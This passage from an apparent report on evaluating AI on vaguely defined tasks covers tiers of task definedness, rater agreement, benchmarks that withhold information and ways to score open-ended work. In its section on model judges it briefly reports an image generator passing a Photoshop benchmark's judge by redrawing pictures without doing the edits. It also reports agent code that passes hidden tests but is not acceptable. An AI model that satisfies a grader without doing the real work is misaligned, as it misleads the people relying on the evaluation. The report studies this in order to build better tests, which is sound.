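| OECD problem solving | Yes: from a specified problem to one nobody has noticed | Partly: from level 4 the system develops its own approach | Not consistently | Partly: levels 4 and 5 involve live social situations | Human-likeness, especially social ability |
| OpenAI's two goals | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Autonomy and length, combined with "well-defined" in one definition |

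## How tasks are sorted into tiers

A scale of definedness is only useful if different people put the same task in the same tier. The four clinic tasks are easy to place because they were invented to illustrate one tier each. An evaluator with several hundred existing tasks has to read each one, along with its materials and scoring instructions, and decide how much they leave open. Raters can use a checklist, follow a rubric that describes each level of a scale, or discuss the tasks as a panel of experts. The examples below were not designed to measure definedness alone, but they give some idea of how well each method works.

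### Checklists of features

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests AI systems, has used a checklist of this kind. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and compared those times with the success rates of AI agents. This gave them each agent's time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. They also had the impression that agents did worse than a task's length predicted when the task was "messy", for example when feedback was unclear or the agent had to look for information.

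To test this, Kwa and colleagues wrote 16 yes-or-no factors, which the current version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines in full. Two contractors and a researcher applied them to the longer tasks in the suite, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. A task's messiness score is the number of factors that apply to it, from 0 to 16. The paper doesn't group the factors, so the groups below follow the four parts of a problem where possible.

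| What the factor concerns | Factors, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Test of success | The scoring is partly hidden, which leaves the best course of action uncertain; the result has to suit an implied purpose as well as the stated conditions |
| Starting state | The solver has to gather information it could not know beforehand |
| Setting | The environment changes by itself; an opponent exploits weak play; several agents or processes need coordinating in real time; it is hard to tell the solver's effects from other causes |
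| Verifiability | Scoring is not purely automatic; the solver has no ready way to check its answer along the way |
| Cost of mistakes | A necessary resource is limited; the solver cannot easily start again; irreversible mistakes are likely |
| Other | The task comes from real life; an unusual constraint makes it harder; the solver has to modify itself or its tools; the solver has to improve its own general performance |

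Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer, and the definitions make some of them quite precise. For instance, hidden scoring counts only if it leaves real doubt about what to do. "How many days were in March 2022?" doesn't qualify, even if nobody has explained how the answer will be scored.

The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST, the main set of software tasks, each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8.1 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. At that rate of 8.1 points, agents' success rate would be almost 40 percentage points lower on a task scoring 8 than on an average task of the same length. However, agents improved about equally fast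 on messier and less messy tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, their success rate on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the less messy half.

These results probably overstate the effect somewhat, because METR's staff chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time. They also can't be extended to the vague end of the scale, where the suite had no tasks. Vague tasks were missing partly because METR's tasks are scored automatically, and a program can only score a task that has a fairly definite test of success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes a later suite of 228 tasks, all of which still have an automated scoring function.

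The checklist has a more basic problem as a measure of definedness. Only seven of its 16 factors concern one of the four parts of a problem, and all 16 count equally. A game of chess against a strong opponent would get at least three points, because the opponent exploits weak play, mistakes are irreversible and the player can't start again. The task "Write eight good bars for piano" would get about the same, because its scoring is partly hidden, it isn't scored automatically and there is no way to check the answer. But only the chess game has a fixed test of success. No factor covers an incomplete list of allowed moves, or people who want different things. An evaluator who wanted tiers of definedness could keep METR's yes-or-no format but would need different questions, and should report the answers for each part separately instead of adding them up.

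### Demand rubrics

A rubric, or written list of scoring criteria, allows finer distinctions than a yes-or-no factor because it can describe each level of a scale. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for the demands a task makes on whoever attempts it. Their method, called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has since appeared in *Nature*. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", and each level has a description and three example tasks. A separate measure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

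The examples are mainly meant to let a language model do the rating, though they also help human raters. Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, almost 290,000 ratings in total. Five people also rated a sample, then settled on joint ratings using the Delphi method, in which raters revise their answers after seeing those of others. Agreement among the five averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect, and agreement between GPT-4o and their joint ratings averaged 0.86.

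The same scales also measure the systems' abilities. A system's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. The open-weight model Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands more on the second scale than the system can handle.

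Zhou and colleagues tested how well the ratings predict success by training a simple statistical model for each of 15 language models, using only a question's demand ratings and how hard its answer was to guess. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 0.5. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate language models.

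| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Language model trained on the question text | Simple word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings had the clearest advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where evaluators most need predictions. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This is probably the 0.88 that the 2025 paper reports for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. That score measures how well the method ranks questions, not the percentage of its predictions that were right.

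None of the 18 scales measures how well-defined a task is. The closest are probably those for identifying relevant information and for knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, but a fully specified puzzle can require a lot of both. Zhou and colleagues invite others to add scales, and the clinic's tasks can illustrate a possible scale for how well-defined the test of success is. At level 0, the task statement would give a test that every competent person applies in the same way, as with the 40 appointment slots. At a middle level, it would name an aim but not say how to weigh it against drawbacks, as with "Cut missed appointments". At the top level, the people affected would disagree about the aim itself. The existing questions would be of little use for testing such a scale because they come from benchmarks with gradable answers, so nearly all of them would be at or near level 0.

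A model used as the rater may also share the blind spots of the systems under test. GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models tested. The method predicted Llama-3.1-405B's performance almost as well as GPT-4o's, which suggests that this overlap did little harm here. But a rater of definedness has to detect what a task leaves out, and a model that tends to fill gaps with plausible assumptions could rate a vague task as clear. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) also try two other models as raters. It would be sensible to do the same for definedness and check the results against human ratings of deliberately incomplete tasks.

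### Expert panels

Before releasing its capability scales, the OECD asked a panel to rate tasks directly. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes how 12 computer scientists considered 13 tasks from tests that certify workers in six occupations, including cosmetology, metalwork and office management. In July 2022 they had a week to rate their confidence that AI could carry out each task, from 0% to 100%, and then discussed the results for three hours.

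The OECD counted a task as settled when at least seven experts answered on the same side. The experts agreed that AI could do four of the tasks and couldn't do five, but reached no majority on the other four. One expert's average confidence across all the tasks was 30%, while another's was 73%. These judgements are long out of date, because they concern the AI of 2022, before ChatGPT. The reasons the experts disagreed are more useful than the judgements, because several would also affect a panel rating how well-defined problems are.

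The descriptions often left out the circumstances of the work. One task was to create a 3D computer model of a part, with no indication of whether the part was a cup or a car. Some experts looked up what a job normally involved, while others made their own assumptions, so they were in effect rating different tasks. Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings, perhaps because the tasks were simpler or because short descriptions hide the difficulties.

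Raters who see only a summary may misjudge how well-defined a task is. They may call it vague because they lack something the solver would have, such as a drawing of the part, or call it clear because the summary omits the complications. Panels therefore need exactly the materials that the solver will get. They also need to know whether any gap in the task is deliberate or an oversight.

In September 2022, the OECD tried to fix these problems by adding videos and job analyses. It also asked the experts to rate AI on separate capabilities instead of whole tasks, using three performance levels for each capability it considered relevant. The experts found the categories unclear and the levels ambiguous, especially where they referred to human performance. Breaking a judgement into parts evidently doesn't help if raters can't tell the parts or the levels apart. Discussion is still the best of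 the three methods for finding out why raters disagree, but it would be too slow for 16,000 questions.

### Labels that raters can apply

In *Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken (2021) tested the wording of levels, among other things, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET recruited 361 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small jobs and asked them to classify AI systems, rather than tasks, from short descriptions. The systems were real and included a missile defence system, a credit scorer and a program that detects icebergs. Each person was randomly assigned one of four classification frameworks, and together they made 1,831 classifications. Three frameworks covered only a system's autonomy and its impact, while the fourth had nine dimensions. Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65% of people chose the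 same level, and accurate if at least 65% chose the level that experts had chosen.

In general, people could say what a system was for but not how it worked, and they were much better at judging impact than autonomy. With the best of the three short frameworks, they classified impact consistently for five of eight systems but autonomy for only two. With the long framework, they did fairly well on a system's impact, users and tasks, but poorly on its data. For three systems, their answers about the data's structure were no better than random. They agreed on the autonomy of only one system, a tool for predicting drug interactions, which 76% rated "medium" and the experts had rated "low".

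The three short frameworks differed mainly in their labels for autonomy:

- "high", "medium", "low" and "none"
- "significant", "some" and "minimal"
- "action", "decision" and "perception", which state what the system does without a person

The last set of labels produced the most consistent and accurate classifications overall, probably because a rater can check these labels against the description. If a system recommends a treatment and a doctor acts on it, the level is "decision", whatever other systems can do. To call the same system "medium", a rater needs to have a range from low to high in mind, and that range will differ from person to person.

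The evidence for descriptive labels is only suggestive. The "high, medium, low" framework also had longer definitions and an extra level, and individual users were about as accurate with "significant, some, minimal" as with the descriptive labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from shorter definitions. Aiken also found that people did better with a summary table of the levels, and that their answers varied more when a description gave no specific use for the system. For a scale of how well-defined problems are, these findings favour labels such as "the statement gives no test of success" over "highly ambiguous", with a one-page summary for raters.

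### Agreement beyond chance

Raters can also agree because they share a bias. In the CSET experiment, people were reluctant to call any system's work non-critical, and many called the credit scorer critical although the experts didn't. If everyone leans towards the same answer, high agreement is weak evidence that they can tell the cases apart.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that allows for this, now called Cohen's kappa:

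κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned categories at random, at the same rates they actually used them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Suppose two raters sort 100 tasks into two tiers:

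| | Rater B: well-defined | Rater B: ill-defined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: well-defined | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Rater A: ill-defined | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agree on 76 + 6 = 82 tasks, so p_o is 0.82. Rater A calls 90% of tasks well-defined and rater B calls 80% well-defined, so by chance they would both say "well-defined" for 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of tasks and "ill-defined" for 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. That makes p_e 0.74, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. Kappa is so low because the raters agreed on only six of the 24 tasks that at least one of them called ill-defined.

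If the raters had agreed on 82 tasks but each had put 50 in each tier, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.64. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the raters, so evaluators should publish the whole table. This problem is probably common, because most benchmarks contain few vague tasks. With three or more tiers, a weighted kappa can treat a disagreement of one tier as less serious than a larger one.

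Published work often doesn't correct agreement figures for chance. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) had three language models assign thousands of agent tasks to occupations and industries. They report that a majority of the models agreed on the occupation for 88.3% of tasks and on the industry for 86.8%. Majority agreement is informative when there are many categories, but with only two tiers, three raters always produce a majority, so the figure would be 100% even if they all guessed.

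The ADeLe figures also need care, because Zhou and colleagues describe the 0.86 agreement between GPT-4o and people as an agreement index in one place and a rank correlation in another. A rank correlation would stay high even if GPT-4o rated every question one level too high, an error that would matter a great deal in a scheme that awards tiers.

### The reference solver

Raters may also disagree because they have different solvers in mind, a difficulty Simon raised with the example of the architect's house. Judging a task by its statement alone reduces this problem, but how well the statement defines the task still depends on what the reader already knows. For example, "Write this in the house style" provides a clear test for someone who has worked at the firm for years but hardly any test for a newcomer.

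Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real repairs from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One job was to write simple comments in ten files. A maintainer needed five minutes, a contractor took an hour and a half, and AI models failed in all 30 attempts. The maintainers had what Kwa and colleagues call context, meaning information that experienced employees use but that most outside experts lack and the task description leaves out. For example, a maintainer may know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. That knowledge is part of the test of success, so it affects how well-defined the task is as well as how long it takes.

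Raters also cannot assume that a change that makes a task vaguer for people makes it vaguer for an AI system. Another METR test involved finding a fact in a collection of documents. METR then replaced the file names with meaningless ones and stopped saying which report contained the answer. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", while the file's name contained "ARA", so o1 often searched for the wrong term, found nothing and guessed. Without the hint, it searched more widely.

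A tier label therefore needs a reference solver, a description of the person for whom the task is well-defined or vague. Some of METR's definitions already include one. METR counts a task as allowing irreversible mistakes if someone at the 20th percentile of people with a background in the field, but no knowledge of the task, would have more than a 20% chance of making such a mistake in the first half of the work. A scale of definedness could use "a qualified professional who has the task's materials but has never worked for this organisation". "Cut missed appointments" stays in the clinic's third tier for that person, but it could belong in the second for a manager who agreed with the doctors last month on which trade-offs are acceptable.

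## Posing the same task with less information

Comparing tiers can mislead even when raters agree on every tier label, because vague tasks also tend to differ from well-defined ones in subject, length and difficulty. *GoldiBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the published results of 94 AI agents. The agents succeeded on 85% of the tasks that only involved operating the image editor GIMP, such as changing a setting, but on 39% of the edits whose instructions named no tool. The gap may exist only because the edits were harder.

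An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by posing the same task several times and withholding more information each time. METR did this on a small scale when it removed a misleading hint from its document search. Because the materials and scoring stay the same, a change in a system's score comes from the missing information. To make the problem less well-defined, the evaluator must withhold part of its definition, since withholding a method only makes the problem harder.

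### Three versions of the same edit

GoldiBench has 500 image-editing tasks in five open-source applications: darktable and RawTherapee for photographs, GIMP for general image editing, Inkscape for drawings and Blender for 3D scenes. Each task has a start image and a hidden program, which is a list of one to five edits with exact settings. Running the hidden program on the start image produces the target image. Yang and colleagues pose each task at three levels:

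- **Tools and values.** The agent receives the edits with their exact settings, but not the target image.
- **Tools only.** The agent receives the target image and the names of the tools, and has to work out how much of each to apply.
- **Goal only.** The agent receives the target image and the application's whole list of 7 to 11 permitted operations, so it has to choose the tools too.

The score depends on ΔE, a standard measure of how different two colours look, averaged over the image. If S is the start image, T the target and R the agent's result, then

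closeness = 1 − ΔE(R, T) / ΔE(S, T)

An exact match has a closeness of 1, an unedited start image has 0, and an edit that moves the image away from the target has a negative value. A result passes if its closeness is at least 0.75 and its ΔE from the target is at most 4. If the start image is 10 units from the target, the result must be within 2.5 units of it. If the start image is 20 units away, a closeness of 0.75 would allow a difference of 5, so the stricter limit of 4 applies.

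Yang and colleagues kept a task only if the hidden program still passed at 0.9 and 1.1 times its proper strength and failed at 0.5 and 1.5 times. An agent therefore has to get the size of the change about right, as well as its kind and rough direction. Only 619 of 7,093 computer-generated candidate tasks passed this and the other checks.

The 25 models tested were twelve open models, eleven agents built to operate graphical interfaces, and two commercial models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1). All 25 edited by using the application with mouse and keyboard. In separate runs, the open and commercial models also edited by writing programs. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

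| Models and method | Tools and values | Tools only | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1, writing programs | 100 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| GPT-6.1, graphical interface | 89.5 | 32.7 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing programs | 100 | 13.4 | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, graphical interface | 98.8 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Twelve open models, writing programs | 86.6–100 | 1.2–10.5 | 0.1–2.6 |
| The other 23 models, graphical interface | 0–60.1 | 0–4.7 | 0–2.0 |

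Every program-writing model with at least 4 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) passed 99–100% of the tasks when it had the tools and values. Without the values, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. In the Qwen3.5 family, the pass rate with only the tools was 1.4% for the smallest model and 10.5% for one about 500 times its size. Pass rates also differed widely between applications, which the averages don't show. When writing programs with the tools given, GPT-6.1 passed 65% of the Inkscape tasks but only 4–11% in each of the other four applications.

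### Why the agents missed the target

Yang and colleagues repeated the tools-only tasks with various kinds of help. Adding the application's manual had no significant effect. On a subset of the tasks, telling the models the measured difference between the start and target images raised GPT-6.1's pass rate from 17% to 47% and Opus 5.5's from 13% to 34%. Showing the open models the same difference as an image had no significant effect. The agents could use a measured difference fairly well but had trouble seeing the difference for themselves.

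The program-writing agents also rarely checked their work. They could render their edit up to four times and compare it with the target, but GPT-6.1 and Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one render. When they had to use all four, GPT-6.1's pass rate rose from 19% to 50% and Opus 5.5's from 13% to 30%. GPT-6.1 reached 62% when it was also told after each round how far its edit was from the target. A large part of the failure therefore came from not checking, which a different prompt or a stricter procedure could partly correct.

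### A stress test of model judges

Yang and colleagues chose a formula over a model judge because they found that judges often fail to notice when an edit is too weak or too strong. They gave five open models the judging instructions from PSBench, a Photoshop benchmark whose judge never sees a correct result. The models judged results for 60 tasks, some correct and some with the edit at half or three times its proper strength. They passed 84% of the correct results, but also 55% of the half-strength ones and 58% of the triple-strength ones. When two of the models could also see a correct result, the pass rates for half-strength and triple-strength edits fell to 22% and 20%. An image generator that redrew the picture without opening Photoshop passed 86–96% of PSBench's hard tasks.

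Stronger judges did better. In another test, the judges saw the target image and 348 candidates. Yang and colleagues knew the correct verdict for each candidate from how they had made it. GPT-6.1 and Opus 5.5 each got 14% wrong, and two open models got 28% and 41% wrong. A human rater got 20% wrong and rejected 3 of 15 nearly exact copies of the target.

The closeness formula agreed with this rater on 72.5% of a larger set of 913 candidates. Near the pass mark, neither the formula nor any judge agreed with the rater much more often than chance. Because there was only one rater, who was not a professional, it is uncertain whether a client would also set the pass mark at 0.75. The model judges' errors are a more serious problem for evaluating vague tasks, which usually have no reference image to compare with. Evaluators who know a judge's error rates can partly correct for them.

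### Withholding the means but not the end

GoldiBench's lower levels withhold information about how to reach the target without changing the target itself. At the goal-only level, the agent still has a start image, a complete list of permitted operations and a picture of the required result. Nothing changes while it works, and a formula determines whether it has succeeded. All four parts of the problem are fixed, so it is well defined, much like the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Revealing a few more digits would make that puzzle easier without making it better defined.

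The fall from 100% to 19% therefore shows how much harder a task can become while staying equally well-defined. The experiment with the measured difference supports this reading. Anyone with the two images could calculate the difference, so stating it added nothing to the specification, yet GPT-6.1's pass rate nearly tripled. GoldiBench does vary how much of the method the practitioner has to supply, which is one of the things graded in the engineering definitions, but its three levels are not steps from well-defined to ill-defined problems.

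Real editing requests leave out different information. Yang and colleagues collected 960 posts from four online forums and found that 99–100% of the requests in the two forums devoted to them named no tool. A client who wants a photograph to look cosier also usually has no finished version to show the editor. To make the goal itself less well-defined, an evaluator would have to remove the target image and leave only the client's sentence. Many different edits might then be acceptable.

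### Taking away the goal

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying how well-defined a task is. It has seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. One version is complete. In each of the others, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The goal, context and constraints correspond roughly to the test of success, the starting state and the allowed moves. In one task, the complete version is a request to count the lines in a file, the version with an ambiguous goal is a request for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal only names the file.

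Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The table shows what percentage of runs, on average, finished the intended task, what percentage kept to the intended constraints, and what percentage did both.

| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
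| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Performance on the complete tasks was a poor guide to performance on the incomplete ones. Of the five models in the study, the two GPT models ranked highest on complete tasks but lowest on average across the incomplete ones. This is good evidence that tests with full instructions don't adequately measure how well models handle tasks with missing information.

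The low scores are harder to interpret because agents are always graded on the original task. An agent given only a file's name fails if it writes a sensible summary of the file when the original task was to count its lines. With the constraints missing, agents finished as many tasks as before but scored zero because they broke rules nobody had told them about. That score shows how much leaving out the rules hurts the user, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the agents acted reasonably on what they knew.

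The same difficulty arises with research questions. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed the kinds of detail that three junior researchers had tended to leave out of their own first questions: the scope, the technical terms and the preferences about the answer. They then gave the shortened questions to three agents that search the literature and write reports. Removing all of these details lowered scores by 60–65% on one benchmark and by 26–53% on two others, but the share of citations that supported the text did not change significantly. One of the original questions was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of the tonsillectomy, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved even though this was a reasonable answer to the shortened question.

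Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, try to filter out cases like this. They remove information from tasks and run agents on the result several times. If every run fails in the same way, a model judge checks whether the agents have completed a different, valid task. For instance, "Find me all users" is a clear request, even if the original asked only for users between 18 and 34. Of 233 candidates from one benchmark, they discarded 18 for this reason. They also label a variant "benign" if agents reliably infer what is missing. This is a practical way to find gaps that matter, but a more capable agent may infer more, so the labels would need rechecking for each new generation of models.

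### Instructions that arrive over several turns

People often give incomplete instructions at first and add details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In a problem about a boy making snowballs, the simulated user first asks how long until he is ready. The user mentions only later that he makes 20 an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% when the pieces came over several turns. In a control, the model received all the pieces at once, to separate the effect of the turns from that of the rewording.

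The models' best attempts were only a little worse than before, but their results varied much more between attempts. They tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then hold on to that solution when new information contradicted it. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date.

Newer models have a similar problem with longer tasks. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) converted 75 programming tasks into sessions with a simulated developer, who starts with a brief request, inspects the agent's work and adds requirements one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when given full instructions but 26.7% in the sessions, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

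Vagueness was probably not the main cause. Some of the best models covered more than 80% of the eventual goals in their first plan, after seeing only the brief request. Raghavendra and colleagues used a model to label the causes of failure. About a third of the labels were for programming errors, and another third were for requirements the agent had been given but forgot. About 14% were for misunderstandings and bad assumptions, and another 12% were for requirements the simulator never mentioned. A specification that arrives late mainly tests whether an agent can keep track of changes and revise its own work. These abilities are useful at the vague end of the scale, but they differ from working out what somebody wants.

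### Asking, guessing and stalling

Most models guess when information is missing. In the study by Wen and colleagues, 74–93% of agents' answers to the most heavily shortened questions from one benchmark showed no sign that the agent had noticed the gap. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18% of cases, and the other two agents did so in about 1% or less. When agents noticed a gap, they more often stated an assumption and carried on than asked about it, but this didn't reliably help. In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers by agents that had noticed nothing, perhaps because agents notice the most damaging gaps.

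A model may guess even when it can recognize that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer the same kind of question directly.

Instructions can partly change this behaviour. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a model to shorten 500 reports of software faults, removing details such as error messages, while a simulated user kept the full reports. Most models asked almost no questions unless told to. When strongly encouraged to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 still asked nothing for 18% of the shortened reports and asked unnecessarily for 3% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the prompts. When required to ask, Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full reports, and the weaker Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

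A model can also succeed by guessing the missing information. Pu and colleagues removed information from software tasks and counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in only 11% of its attempts and succeeded on 79% of the tasks, whether or not it could ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, which raised its success rate to 91%, from 69% when it could not ask.

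Some agents stall, or stop without finishing. In AM-Bench this is sometimes the right response, because nobody answers the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average result on the complete task. By this estimate, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, from 25.0% to 31.6% when the goal was ambiguous, and from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing. An agent can see that it has no goal, but it can't see that a constraint has been left out. Similarly, Pu and colleagues noticed that a vague phrase like "the file" often led to confident mistakes, while deleting the phrase could prompt a question.

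The harness also affects how often agents ask. In one of the four harnesses that Huang and colleagues used, agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three. A result about asking therefore applies only to the combination of model and harness tested.

### Should a good question count as success?

In the clinic, a good response to "Cut missed appointments" probably begins by asking the manager which trade-offs are acceptable. An ordinary benchmark would give no credit for that question, so an agent that guessed correctly would score the same as one that asked, even though its next guess might be wrong.

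Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, score the questions themselves. They altered 300 programming and database tasks so that each contains three to five "blockers", which are pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing says how short a quick stop is. The agent discovers most blockers only after starting work, and can put questions to a simulated person. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking. They combine two measures into a score called Ask-F1:

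Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so an agent that asks about everything scores poorly.

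Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks with full information but 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask, and no other model did better. It also had the best result on the programming tasks, 9.4%, even though its Ask-F1 of 29.9% was the lowest of the four models. Scale Labs, which publishes the benchmark's results, attributes this kind of mismatch to luck on a few tasks. Luck may be the explanation, but Opus 4.6 resolved about as many blockers as the best of the other models and lost most of its Ask-F1 by asking irrelevant questions. It may have succeeded because it got the information it needed, even if its extra questions would have annoyed a user.

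There are good reasons not to count a question as a success in itself. Questions take up someone's time, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that results on software tasks often level off or get worse as agents ask more. The right number also depends on the user. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, but when they said the user was a busy executive, it asked 124. In the dialogues examined in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people seldom asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on their best interpretation, so a test that required a question about every ambiguity would fail many competent people.

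A better approach would be to report both how often a system finishes the task when someone answers its questions and how well it chooses what to ask. The test should include some tasks with no information removed, because otherwise a system that always asks would seem good at noticing what is missing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) does this by removing information from only half of its tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) shows why this matters, because methods that asked about vague instructions at similar rates differed substantially in how well they judged whether a question was needed. If nobody is available to answer, a run that ends with a necessary question should have its own category, since the agent has neither finished the work nor made a mistake.

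All of these tests make a task vague by hiding part of a complete specification from the agent, while the simulated user usually still has the full version. Trinh and colleagues even require every blocker to have a single, unambiguous resolution. So none of the tests shows what an agent does when asking a question reveals a conflict of values, such as one between the clinic's manager and its doctors. The agent would then have to decide whom else to consult, or who has the right to choose.

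## Scoring work that has no single right answer

HiL-Bench and AM-Bench can score an agent because someone holds a complete specification of each task. Many real tasks have no such specification. The clinic's manager might accept any of a dozen plans for cutting missed appointments, so an evaluator has to separate good plans from bad ones without a reference answer. The table lists six ways to do this, roughly in order of how precisely someone has to define the test of success beforehand.

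| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | A program that tests the result | Pass or fail |
| List of success criteria | Yes-or-no statements that are true of every acceptable result | A verdict on each statement, often combined into one pass or fail |
| Rubric with graded anchors | Several aspects of the work, with a description of what earns a low, middle or high score | A score for each aspect, and an average |
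| Model judge | An AI model with marking instructions, and some verdicts by people to check it against | Verdicts or scores |
| Blind comparison | A professional's work on the same task, and reviewers who don't know which is which | How often reviewers prefer or accept the system's work |
| Expert panel | The work and several experts | A spread of verdicts, with reasons |

Evaluators often combine these methods. A model judge, for example, usually applies a list of criteria or a rubric that people have written.

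### Automatic checks

A program can check every constraint on the clinic's schedule, but in most other work it can check only part of what people want. METR's *Research Update* (2025) measures how much such checks miss in software, where the usual check is a set of tests of how the new code behaves when run.

METR tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. They had also written tests that the agent couldn't see. The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes.

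Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the original working time.

The sample is small, the model dates from early 2025, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, so the zero result can't be used to judge current systems. The kinds of fault are more informative. Both projects have established standards for documentation and formatting, so these requirements were fairly well defined, but the tests didn't cover them.

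Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. This seems to be the rarer of the two faults where people have screened the tests for it. On one screened benchmark, METR (2026) found only one of 27 software issues where the tests had rejected valid code.

### Lists of success criteria

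A list of criteria lets very different results pass, as long as they share certain features. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) uses such lists to grade work on everyday requests. Each of its 100 tasks comes with a cluttered collection of files, such as old emails, receipts and saved web pages. A model judges 90 of the tasks using a total of 721 yes-or-no criteria, and automatic tests grade the other ten. Roughly half of the criteria check whether the work is correct, and the rest check whether it is safe, for example that it doesn't reveal a private calendar entry.

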